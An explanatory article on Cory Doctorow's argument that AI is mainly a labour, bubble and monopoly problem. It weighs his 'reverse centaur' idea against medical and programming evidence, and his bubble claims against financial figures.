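# Cory Doctorow's critique of AI as a labour, bubble and monopoly problem

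## Who Cory Doctorow is and what he argues about AI

Cory Doctorow is a Canadian-British science fiction writer, blogger and digital-rights activist. Between 2020 and 2026 he developed an argument about artificial intelligence, focused mostly on money and work, in magazine columns, blog posts, lectures and finally a book. He argues that investors pay for AI hoping to replace well-paid employees, that the technology cannot do those employees' jobs, and that the boom is a speculative bubble whose collapse will impoverish people far outside the industry. He considers fear of a superintelligent machine a distraction that helps AI companies raise money.

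### Career and recurring ideas

Doctorow's first novel, *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, came out in January 2003. It was the first novel released under a Creative Commons licence, which let readers share the electronic edition freely as long as they made no money from it. Copyright has also been a main subject of his activism. He spent four years as European affairs coordinator of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online. He returned in 2015 to fight digital rights management, the software locks that companies put on the books, music and devices they sell. Lawfare's author page for Doctorow lists him as an adviser to the foundation. In January 2020 he left the group blog Boing Boing after 19 years and soon began Pluralistic, which he writes alone. He also writes a column for *Locus*, the science fiction trade magazine.

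His best-known idea before the AI book was "enshittification", his name for the staged decline of an online platform. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has examples of the word from 2013, but Doctorow gave it this meaning in November 2022, and the American Dialect Society chose it as its word of the year for 2023. One of his examples is Amazon's shop. At first the company served shoppers by selling goods below cost and shipping them free to subscribers of its Prime service, which tied people to the site. The number of shoppers then attracted independent sellers, who did well for a while. Once they too depended on Amazon, the company raised its fees, and by 2023 it was keeping more than 45 per cent of each sale price. It also sold places in the search results, and Doctorow found that advertisements made up half of the first five pages for "cat beds". By this stage the platform serves only its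 shareholders, but shoppers and sellers stay because they can find each other there.

Doctorow's argument about AI begins with the company at the end of that process, which dominates its market and has little room left to grow. Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026) describes his AI book as a follow-up of sorts to *Enshittification*, which he published in October 2025.

Doctorow asks of every gadget who it does things for and who it does them to. He sees asking this as the proper job of a science fiction writer, because the technology seldom determines the answer. He says executives like to pretend that it does. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow (2025) calls this "vulgar Thatcherism", after Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative. He argues that the head of Google would like people to think that nobody can search the web without being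 spied on, and that the heads of AI companies would like them to think that AI tools can only be used to displace workers.

### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Doctorow uses "centaur" to mean a person who is assisted by a machine and decides when and how to use it. Somebody driving a car or typing with autocomplete is a centaur. A reverse centaur is a person made to assist a machine, at a pace and on terms that the machine or the employer sets.

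Doctorow's standard example is the Amazon delivery driver. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, the text of a lecture he gave at the University of Washington in December 2025, he describes a driver working in a cabin full of AI cameras. The cameras track the driver's eyes, with points taken off for looking in a forbidden direction, and the driver's mouth, because Amazon does not allow singing on the job. If the driver misses the quota, the boss finds out. Doctorow calls the driver "a peripheral for a van", there only because the van cannot drive itself or carry a parcel from the kerb to the porch.

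Doctorow used the example of Amazon's drivers before the lecture, in *Chevron bought the US justice system*, a batch of posts from 19 March 2021 named after the first of them. He drew on a report by Caitlin Harrington in *Wired*. About 158,000 drivers then worked for 2,500 contractors, wearing Amazon uniforms and driving Amazon vans without being Amazon employees. A shift could involve delivering 300 parcels in ten hours. A camera system called Netradyne scored the drivers' faces, deducted points for a yawn and alerted a manager. Doctorow's retelling is openly hostile, and he calls the face-scoring "digital phrenology". He gives no source in the lecture for the ban on singing.

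That post links back to *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI* (Doctorow, 2021), published on 17 February 2021, which contains his earliest use of "reverse centaur" that can be dated with confidence. It appeared 21 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and does not discuss chatbots. Its subjects are Amazon's warehouses and Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that gives low-paid pieceworkers small mental tasks that software cannot do. In the warehouses, robots bring the goods and people pick them out, because robots are bad at grasping objects of many shapes. Doctorow cited Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times*, who reported that a worker on foot picks about 100 items an hour and a worker in the automated system more than 300. The robots could have spared people the walking and lifting, but instead they set a punishing pace. "The problem here isn't automation, it's power," Doctorow concluded,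 and he thought a union would make the difference.

In April 2022, *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs* (Doctorow, 2022) extended the idea to gig work. It compared the Amazon driver with a chess master who plays with the help of a program. Both are closely coupled to machines, but the chess master is the head and the program is the body, while the driver is the body and the machine is the head. "Chickenized" refers to American poultry farmers, who are independent businesspeople in name but have only one possible buyer. The buyer tells them what to feed the birds and when to turn the lights off, and reveals the price only when the birds come to market. Doctorow saw the same arrangement at DoorDash, a delivery company whose app hid a courier's full pay for a job until the job was over.

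In that essay, Doctorow admired technical remedies as well as political ones. An app called Para showed couriers a job's hidden pay before they accepted it. Drivers in Indonesia used modified apps that gave the dispatch system a false location, so they could pick up passengers at a railway station without sitting in the traffic around it. The drivers were doing the same work but had taken back some of the decisions, which for Doctorow moved them towards being centaurs.

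The origin of the older word "centaur" is less clear than Doctorow makes it sound. He has credited it at various times to "automation theorists", to AI researchers and to AI circles. In *The future of Amazon coders is the present of Amazon warehouse workers* (2025), he writes that automation theory describes both centaurs and reverse centaurs, but his link goes to his own post of March 2021. The written record suggests that the word came from chess. In June 1998, the former world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov at León in Spain, with each man consulting a chess program. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* lists this as the first contest of its kind. By December 2001 players on an internet newsgroup were calling this "centaur chess", as O'Toole (2026) showed in *centaur / reverse centaur*, on the American Dialect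 Society's mailing list. Some writers credit Kasparov with coining the term, but the list's members could not confirm this, and he seems to have said "advanced chess".

O'Toole found an earlier use of the image from 1929, when the novelist Booth Tarkington called racing drivers and stunt pilots a centaur, "half-man, half-machine". In a lecture printed in 1955, Robert C. Pollock applied it to someone living by "a clock-determined schedule" in a world arranged in advance, which is closer to Doctorow's driver than to any chess master. Like Doctorow, the computer scientist Spyridon Samothrakis reversed the chess term, warning of "reverse centaurs" in the journal *PLOS One* in September 2021. He argued that software can manage taxi drivers more easily than it can drive taxis.

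### How the argument grew

In *Full Employment*, published in *Locus* in July 2020, Doctorow (2020) saw no way for better machine learning to lead to a general AI, just as better horse-breeding does not lead to an internal combustion engine. He added that even if a general AI arrived the next day, climate change would supply 200 to 300 years of work for everyone, beginning with moving the world's coastal cities inland. That November, in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*, Doctorow (2020) explained his doubts about general AI by saying that machine learning is a tool for statistical inference, as when a phone learns to suggest "darling" after "hey".

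In December 2023, Doctorow (2023) extended his argument to AI's finances in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*. He assumed that AI was a bubble and asked whether it would leave behind something useful, as the dotcom crash left cheap servers and a generation of trained programmers, or next to nothing, as he expected of cryptocurrency. He doubted that the largest models would outlive the bubble, because mistakes are dangerous in most of the uses that pay well, and the harmless uses pay little.

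By March 2025 he was writing that Amazon's programmers were coming under the kind of control already imposed on its drivers and warehouse staff. He drafted the book that summer and turned the draft into a lecture at Cornell University in September. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, Doctorow (2025) called the lecture his first speech about AI. A worried student there kept asking what could be done about the coming crash, and Doctorow kept answering that it was already inevitable. His University of Washington lecture in December covered the whole thesis in about 40 minutes.

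MCD/Farrar, Straus and Giroux published the book on 23 June 2026 as *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*; its earlier title was "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to AI". According to Kirkus Reviews, Doctorow argues that claims that AI will transform work are a coded message to investors, meant to make mature companies look young. Doctorow told Ars Technica that he had made "the tactical error of being sick of talking about AI", had written a book to explain why, and now had to talk about it.

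Between the first column and the book, Doctorow changed his mind about jobs more than about machines. In 2020 he denied that automation would cause an employment crisis. By 2025 he still thought AI couldn't do the work, but he expected mass dismissals because a salesman only has to persuade an employer that the machine is good enough. He returned to part of his earlier argument when he told the student at Cornell that a different government might respond to the crash with a jobs guarantee, the policy he had proposed in "Full Employment".

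### The argument in outline

In its finished form, as Doctorow gave it in Washington, the argument runs as follows.

1. Monopolists need a growth story. Investors pay far more for shares in a company they expect to grow, and a company that already holds 90 per cent of its market cannot grow much there. Its executives therefore promote one new frontier after another: online video, cryptocurrency, the metaverse, and now AI.
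2. The story they tell about AI is that it will replace workers. An employer dismisses someone, keeps half of the salary and pays the other half to the AI company. The sums become large enough to excite investors only if the workers are well paid.
3. AI does the work badly. It can help people with their jobs, but it cannot take the jobs over. An AI salesman can still convince an employer that it can.
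4. The remaining workers absorb the errors. They become "humans in the loop", people assigned to check or approve what an automated system produces. Doctorow thinks they will miss rare mistakes, because nobody stays alert for things that seldom happen (he calls this automation blindness), and that their real function is to take the blame, as what the writer Dan Davies calls an accountability sink.
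5. The bubble bursts. AI companies lose money, their investors eventually stop paying, and the big models go dark. By then the dismissed workers have retrained or retired, and nobody is left to do the work.
6. Talk of superintelligence helps to sell the story. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Doctorow considers the idea absurd, and convenient for the industry as well, since a machine strong enough to end the world sounds like one that could earn a great deal of money.

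These claims are partly independent of each other. Only the third is about what AI can do. If it is false, most of the fourth claim's support is gone, because the people checking the AI's work would have few errors to answer for. Workers would still be dismissed, and Doctorow grants that society would still have to work out what to do for them. The bubble could burst whether or not AI is capable, because a product can work well and still cost more than its customers will pay. Doctorow's 2023 column based that prediction largely on the cost of running the models, including the electricity for each query. The sixth claim is about the motives and effects of talk about AI's danger, and it could be true of the industry's publicity even if the danger were real. *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a review by a long-standing admirer of his, challenges his cynicism on this point.

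Doctorow does not object to the software itself, and he uses it. He once wanted to quote something from a podcast but could not remember which one. He says he downloaded Whisper, a free transcription model made by OpenAI, to his laptop and gave it the last 30 hours of audio he had listened to. An hour or two later he had transcripts good enough to search, and he found the passage and checked it against the recording. He says he was a centaur because he chose the tool and could drop it whenever it stopped being useful. He objects to employers imposing such tools on people who have no say, and to investors financing the tools on the promise that employers will do so. He told his audience in Washington that if computer scientists had come up with the same programs over a few quiet years without a bubble, most people would have been pleasantly surprised, and "we'd call them 'plugins.'"

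## How AI turns workers into reverse centaurs

### The sale and the dismissals

In his December 2025 lecture, Doctorow begins his account of how AI changes a job by imagining an AI salesman's pitch to the chief executive of Kaiser, the American health company that runs Doctorow's hospital. The salesman says Kaiser can save $20m a year by dismissing nine in ten of its radiologists. Kaiser would pay $10m of that to the AI company and keep the rest. The remaining radiologists would check the AI's diagnoses. Doctorow made up these figures to illustrate the deal, but he uses the same even split elsewhere. In *AI and amateurism* (June 2026), he wrote that for every million dollars' worth of programmers an employer fires, half a million goes to the AI company.

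Because of this split, Doctorow thinks the industry is after the jobs of highly paid workers such as radiologists, since half of an illustrator's salary wouldn't justify a sales call. He jokes that all commercial illustrators together earn less than one OpenAI campus spends on kombucha, and he regards AI art as advertising for the product. Employers may still dismiss illustrators, but the savings are too small to matter to investors. Programmers are so well paid and sought after that if AI can replace them, employers will believe it can replace anyone.

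Doctorow, who has a treatable cancer, would welcome AI in radiology if his hospital used it to give radiologists an instant second opinion. The hospital would tell them to look again whenever the AI flagged a tumour they might have missed. They might then get through 98 X-rays a day instead of 100. Care would improve and cost slightly more. He argues that nobody is investing hundreds of billions of dollars to achieve that.

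### Checking at speed and taking the blame

Doctorow does not say in the lecture how fast the remaining radiologists would have to work. For illustration, a radiologist who checks 100 X-rays a day, Doctorow's figure, over eight hours without breaks has 4.8 minutes for each. If one radiologist in ten stayed and the number of scans did not change, each would have to check 1,000 a day, with about 29 seconds for each.

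Automation blindness sets in at this step because the AI is usually right, so the person checking it seldom sees a mistake and gets little practice at finding one. Doctorow compares this to airport security staff, who are very good at spotting water bottles because they see them all day, but miss the guns and bombs that government testers smuggle through. Slowing the work down would give a radiologist more time per scan, but the AI's errors would be just as rare.

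The radiologist signs the diagnosis and so becomes an accountability sink, the person who takes the blame when the AI misses a tumour. Doctorow thinks the hospital keeps a few radiologists mainly for this purpose, so it benefits from employing them even if they never catch an error.

The law gives this some support. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of doctors working with AI, Sánchez (2026) notes that doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring the recommendation if they reject a right one. Sánchez also cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Daniel Sokol reported that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. Those claims are against the health service, so the employer has not escaped responsibility. But Sokol also reported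 that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, had received referrals of individual doctors for misusing AI.

### The summer reading list

Doctorow's clearest example of the process comes from journalism. In 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading guide, supplied by the media company Hearst, that included books a chatbot had invented. Readers mocked the freelance writer whose name was on it. Jason Koebler of 404 Media then noticed that the same man had written almost all of a 64-page supplement. As an intern, Koebler had worked on similar lists in a team of three, supervised by an experienced journalist and supported by fact-checkers. Doctorow concluded that the freelancer was doing the work of dozens of people, that he could not have done it without AI, and that his real job was to take the blame for its mistakes.

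He contrasts this with his own use of Whisper to find a podcast quotation, where he chose the tool and set the pace. In *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2026) quotes a passage from the book in which Doctorow turns this contrast into a general rule. When some people say a tool is useless and others swear by it, Doctorow bets that employers imposed it on the first group and that the second group chose it.

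The two cases differ in more than who chose to use AI, though. Doctorow admits that nobody knows whether the freelancer's boss told him to use it. If the freelancer chose it himself, the workload made him a reverse centaur, and Doctorow's rule about choice does not quite fit. Checking was also much easier for Doctorow, because Whisper gave him a timecode and he could listen to the passage in seconds. The freelancer would have had to look up every title in a long supplement. Checking is also easy in Doctorow's favourite example of a programmer who benefits from AI, who generates a web page's style sheets and then tests them by looking at the page in several browsers. Some of what Doctorow attributes to control may be due to how easily a person can check the result.

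### Do overseers fail?

Researchers have tested several parts of Doctorow's claim about overseers, with mixed results. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced.

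Another experiment was closer to Doctorow's missed tumour. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, they typically found 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent with the AI.

These are large effects, but the machines in both experiments made mistakes far more often than a working system would. The experiments therefore show that people defer to a machine, which is slightly different from losing concentration because nothing ever goes wrong. In another experiment, physicians did about as badly when the same bad advice appeared to come from a human expert.

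Doctorow cites *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study covered four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed these 1,443 colonoscopies. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

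That measures lost skill, because the AI was switched off and there were no machine errors to overlook. AI may not have caused the decline, since the patients or the season may also have changed. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* gives the detection rate with the AI switched on as 25.3 per cent, which is also below the earlier figure. That could mean the doctors had become worse even with help, or that there were fewer adenomas to find.

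A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before that period and 27.2 per cent after it, a difference well within chance. The AI had not helped this group while they were using it, so perhaps they had never come to rely on it. Inexperienced doctors did better with the AI and were no worse than before once it was removed. The trial ran for longer than the Polish study and was designed to answer this question, so loss of skill now looks possible rather than established.

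The best evidence against Doctorow's account of radiology is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each one from 1 to 10 for risk, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas.

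*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 per 1,000 screened without it. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other, a reduction of 44.2 per cent, with no significant increase in false alarms. The trial also ruled out a large increase in cancers that emerged after a clear screening, which could have meant that radiologists using AI were missing more of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

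Breast screening should produce automation blindness, since more than 99 women in 100 have nothing to find, yet the radiologists did well. But they worked differently from those in the Kaiser pitch, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram and the workload fell by less than half. The trial does undermine Doctorow's suggestion that AI which makes radiology more accurate will also make it more expensive, at least as far as radiologists' time is concerned. A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, points out that screening programmes are short of radiologists, so the time saved need not lead to dismissals.

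### Programmers in 2026

Doctorow's claim that "AI can't do your job" is hardest to defend in programming, where his case rests on mistakes that look like correct code. For example, an AI may get the name of a library (a ready-made component that programmers add to their software) wrong by guessing it from the pattern of similar names. Attackers can predict the wrong name and publish malicious code under it, which the program then installs. Experienced programmers might notice the mistake, but they are the ones employers most want to dismiss because they are expensive.

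Doctorow is enthusiastic about people using vibe coding, in which a person describes a program and an AI writes it, to make tools for themselves, such as an app one journalist told him about that showed an alert whenever a plane flew overhead. In *The difference between "today's task" and "accretive work"* (July 2026), he distinguished such tools from software that other people will use, maintain and improve. He quoted a programmer in aviation who thought nobody should fly again, because of the AI-written code he had been made to approve.

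AI now writes that second kind of software too. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in the language Rust. This took about three and a half months and cost an estimated $120,000 in AI use, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

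Rewriting programs suits AI because the old program shows what the new one should do, which makes a rewrite easier to check than a new design. But the result is still a large amount of production code. Doctorow's description of the programmer's new job has held up better than his view of the AI itself. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct AI and review its code instead of writing code line by line, which he calls marking the AI's homework. Whether this makes them reverse centaurs depends on who sets the pace, and the engineer at GitHub seems to have been in charge of the machines.

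Doctorow's emphasis may be shifting. He introduced *Personal computing*, a post of 30 November 2026, with the line "Vibe coding fixes all the things", followed by a question about where the next developers of free and open-source software will come from. This worry about how people will learn to develop software would remain even if the AI's code were excellent.

The evidence on layoffs is weaker than the evidence on what AI can do. Doctorow said in the lecture that technology companies had fired 500,000 workers in three years, but he did not say how many of them AI had replaced, and the period began around the time ChatGPT came out. Dash (2026) predicted that bosses would be ruthless with people who had taken up coding mainly as a stable job.

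Economy-wide figures do not yet suggest mass replacement of workers. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses used AI, as did over 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and the share was not rising. If employers across the economy were keeping half the salaries of the workers they had dismissed, more of them should have reported an effect on profit. But these surveys do not count dismissals, and they could easily miss heavy job losses in one occupation.

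### If the machine is good enough

In some narrow medical tasks, AI may already be good enough to work without a radiologist. A 2026 systematic review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, includes a trial in which AI reading alone was not meaningfully worse at finding cancer than two radiologists. In a randomised trial of harder diagnostic puzzles, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors scored 74 per cent with ordinary reference material and 76 per cent when they could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so working with a doctor did not improve its result. The trial used written cases rather than patients, and the model is old.

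A competent AI strengthens the sales pitch and makes dismissals more likely. It also worsens automation blindness in one respect, because rarer mistakes are harder to watch for. If an AI made one mistake in 10,000 scans, a radiologist checking 1,000 a day would encounter one every ten working days on average and would probably miss it. Patients might still be better off, because there would be so few mistakes. The radiologist would have a tedious job with little effect on anyone's health, and would serve as an accountability sink in almost the same way, still having to answer for the mistakes that got through.

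Doctorow wants patients to side with radiologists because both have something to lose from bad diagnoses. This political strategy is weaker if the AI is good, because radiologists can then appeal to patients' sympathy but no longer to their self-interest. He concedes in the lecture that somebody worried about cancer might reasonably accept the dismissal of America's 32,000 radiologists if it meant that nobody would ever go without a scan. That person would support retraining or a basic income for the radiologists, but would still want the machine.

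Daniel Miessler, a writer on security and AI, objects that Doctorow's message leaves workers unprepared. This seems right about programmers. Someone who believes that AI cannot do the work has less reason to learn the tools, save money or look for another occupation. Doctorow does warn workers that they may lose their jobs anyway, because a salesman can fool their employer. But someone who expects a foolish decision may hope that the employer will regret it and hire people back, and so prepares differently from someone who expects lasting competition from a machine.

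### Unions instead of a new copyright

Doctorow's remedies are about bargaining power, so not all of them depend on AI doing the work badly. He first rejects the one many artists prefer, a new right to control whether AI companies may train models on their work. As he describes it, training means making temporary copies of web pages, counting things in them and publishing the results as a model. He thinks all of this is legal and should remain legal. A ban on the copying would also affect search engines, the Internet Archive and a man in Austria who collected supermarkets' prices online and showed that the supermarkets were colluding.

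He also thinks artists would never receive the money. American copyright has grown steadily since 1976, while creative workers' share of the industry's income has fallen. Five publishers, four studios and three record labels dominate the market, and they would use their standard contracts to take the new right from artists. Doctorow compares giving artists more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money. When Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney, he thought their objection was that it had not paid them.

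Doctorow prefers the US Copyright Office's existing rule that nobody can own the copyright in AI-generated work. If a studio makes a film entirely with AI, anyone may copy and sell it, so the studio must pay people to do creative work if it wants to own the result. A video editor could still use AI to change where 200 extras are looking, because the film as a whole would remain a human work.

The rule has gaps, some of which Doctorow sets out in *Formalities* (October 2026). If somebody creatively rewrites a few sentences of an AI-generated novel, those sentences are protected. Choosing the best of many generated images may also result in a thin copyright. Because an outsider cannot easily tell which parts are free to copy, a publisher might hire one person to touch up a lot of machine output, a job much like that of the man with the reading list. The rule also does little for workers at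 employers such as hospitals, which do not sell copyrighted works and have no need to own a diagnosis.

Sectoral bargaining, in which all the workers in an industry negotiate one contract with all its employers, would reach further. Doctorow's model is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI, leaving writers close to his definition of a centaur. He says the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made such bargaining illegal for most American workers. This is a little too strong, because employers may still agree to bargain as a group, though unions have few ways to make them. Doctorow would rather campaign to restore sectoral bargaining than to expand copyright, because every worker in the country could gain from it, whereas artists in a copyright campaign would be allied with their bosses.

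A strong reply from creators who want AI companies to license their work is that many of them have no boss. American law treats novelists and freelance illustrators as independent businesses, and competition law generally prevents them from agreeing on prices. Screenwriters can bargain collectively because the studios employ them, and the studios usually own the copyright in their scripts. Novelists who have kept their copyright have no union to bargain for them, and that copyright is their main bargaining power. Copyright produced Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement with authors, even if Doctorow is right that the company was paying for downloading pirated books and not for training on them.

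The law is also less settled than he suggests. Two California judges accepted AI companies' fair-use defences in June 2025, but one of them said that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a competitor's case summaries to train a legal search tool (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). Legislators could also create a right that works differently from existing ones, giving creators a payment for training that no contract can sign away. That would answer much of the objection about lunch money, but it would not stop a studio or a magazine from using the licensed model to replace creators.

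## Why he calls the AI boom a bubble made by monopolies

Doctorow supports workers' campaigns over AI partly because he thinks they threaten the industry's funding. Investors fund AI in the hope that it will make labour cheaper, so they should invest less if that seems less likely. He argues that large technology companies need investors to believe in these savings, in part because of how stock markets value growth.

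### What a company loses when it stops growing

A company's price-to-earnings ratio is its market value divided by its yearly profit. In his December 2025 lecture, Doctorow gave a ratio of 36 for Amazon and 10 for Target, an American retailer. At those ratios, $10bn of profit would make Amazon worth $360bn and Target worth $100bn. If investors started valuing Amazon at Target's ratio, Amazon would lose $260bn, or 72 per cent of its value, while earning the same profit.

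Growth matters this much because a share is a claim on future profits, as Doctorow explained in a Salon interview, *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026). For a company that pays out all its profit, the ratio of its value to its yearly profit is 1 / (r − g), where r is the yearly return investors require and g is the yearly rate at which they expect profits to grow for ever. If investors require 10 per cent, a company that will never grow is worth 10 times its profit, while one worth 36 times its profit has to grow by 7.2 per cent a year. If investors cut that growth forecast to 5 per cent, the ratio drops to 20 and the company loses 44 per cent of its value, although it is still growing.

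A company that investors come to see as mature also loses spending power. Doctorow says that Amazon can outbid Target for a smaller company or a sought-after engineer because it can offer shares, which it makes by "typing zeroes into a spreadsheet". Target has to offer dollars, which it can get only from customers or lenders. Each new share leaves existing shareholders with a smaller slice, and the same purchase shrinks that slice more when the company is worth less. To buy a start-up for $3.6bn, a company worth $360bn gives up about 1 per cent of itself, while a company worth $100bn gives up 3.6 per cent. Employees whose pay comes partly in shares also take a pay cut when the share price falls, and the best of them leave. So executives at a company like Google, with 90 per cent of the search market, have good reason to fear that investors will call it mature.

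Doctorow's example is Facebook. In early 2022 it reported slightly slower American growth than it had expected, and it lost $240bn of market value in a day. News reports roughly match his figure, putting the loss at between $230bn and $250bn, at the time the largest one-day fall in any company's value. But investors had other worries too. Facebook's daily users worldwide had dipped for the first time, Apple's new privacy settings threatened about $10bn of its advertising revenue, and the company had just disclosed a loss of about $10bn on its virtual-reality business. That last loss complicates Doctorow's example, because virtual reality was Facebook's new growth story and investors disliked the cost.

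Apple fits Doctorow's argument less well. It dominates its markets as he describes, but it has spent far less on AI than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, and in late 2025 investors still valued it at more than 30 times its yearly profit. A mature company that customers cannot easily leave may keep a high valuation relative to its profit without a new market to grow into. Doctorow partly allows for this when he says the big fall in valuation comes if investors "don't trust your pricing power".

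### How monopoly comes into it

A company that has filled its own market needs another to grow into, and Doctorow thinks an imaginary one works best. He argued in Red Pepper's *Cory Doctorow: AI bubbles, bosses and sci-fi* (2026) that rivals can dispute a company's claim that it will take over an existing market, but nobody disputes a claim to a market that does not exist yet. He thinks executives care less about having a working product than about keeping investors convinced until the next story comes along, though he does not accuse them of making bets they expect to lose.

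Monopoly also helps to sell AI. In *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, Doctorow (2026) argues that companies that are "the only game in town" can replace staff with AI that does the job worse. This connects the AI book to enshittification. Shoppers stay on a worsening platform because they have nowhere better to go, and they will put up with a chatbot that cannot solve their problem for the same reason.

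This argument fits badly with the claim that AI is a bubble. If a company can replace its staff with a bad chatbot and lose no customers, it saves money and can keep paying for the chatbot. AI would then harm the public and still make money. For AI to be a bubble, the AI companies must also be unable to charge enough to cover their costs.

In October 2026 Doctorow added a reason for investors to like AI even if they have no monopoly to protect. Doctorow (2026), in *Swapping money for expertise*, contrasts today's AI with an older kind that needed a model of its subject. To apply that kind to the pancreas, programmers had to hire somebody who understood the pancreas. Today's "theory-free" AI looks for statistical patterns in huge amounts of data, which takes computing power instead of an expert. In an interview that month, Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he said that experts, who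 have little money, have long held power of their own because they have knowledge that people with money mostly lack. A technology that lets money replace knowledge removes that power as an obstacle to people with money.

The contrast is too sharp, because coding assistants often include conventional tools that check whether a program is valid, as Doctorow notes, and AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of expert researchers. But the argument still explains why a pension fund or a Gulf state might favour AI over a business that depends on scarce specialists.

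### The evidence he gives

Doctorow cites circular financing as evidence of a bubble: AI companies invest in each other, and the investment returns to them as revenue. In his September 2025 account, Microsoft invests in OpenAI by giving it $10bn of free use of Microsoft's servers. OpenAI records a $10bn investment, and Microsoft reports $10bn of revenue after OpenAI uses the credit. Nvidia, which makes the chips, invests in data-centre companies that spend the money on Nvidia chips.

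Companies announce such deals openly. That same month Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with Nvidia's equipment. These deals are not necessarily fraudulent, because Microsoft does supply the computing and OpenAI does use it. But a sale funded with the seller's own money is weak evidence of demand from anyone else, and such sales stop when the investment stops.

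Doctorow also says that seven AI companies make up more than a third of the stock market. Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (2026), drawing on his book, names them as Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Tesla and Amazon and gives their share as 35 per cent. That was about right in late 2025 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but their share of the whole market was smaller. Calling them AI companies is misleading, since Apple mostly sells phones and Tesla cars. When the student at Cornell asked whether a third of the market was in seven AI companies with "no way to become profitable", Doctorow answered, "Yes, that's right." But Google alone made $132bn of profit in 2025. The companies losing money were OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither was on the stock market. A crash could badly hurt the seven companies' share prices while leaving them very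 profitable.

Doctorow has used the figure of $1.4tn to mean different things. In Red Pepper, he described it as money "committed" and linked to an October 2025 Reuters story about the plans of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That sum was what OpenAI alone had agreed to pay over several years. Two weeks later, in the July 2026 post, he wrote that AI's backers had already spent over $1.4tn, most of it in the past year.

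Actual spending was probably lower than Doctorow's figure. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410bn on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists plans totalling up to $740bn for 2026. If the four companies had spent half of that by July, their total over 18 months was about $780bn, including some spending unrelated to AI. Adding other companies and earlier years would bring the total closer to Doctorow's figure.

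He also mocks a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that AI would be worth $13tn, a figure he gives as $16tn in the book. He reconstructs it by multiplying America's 32,000 radiologists by an average salary of $360,000 and taking 80 per cent, which comes to $9.2bn, then imagining the same calculation for every occupation. The bank instead calculated that companies in the S&P 500 might gain about $920bn a year from adopting AI, and that the stock market would value those gains at $13tn to $16tn. That is still a forecast about saving labour, which is Doctorow's point, but the trillions come from multiplying the annual gains by a price-to-earnings ratio of between 14 and 17.

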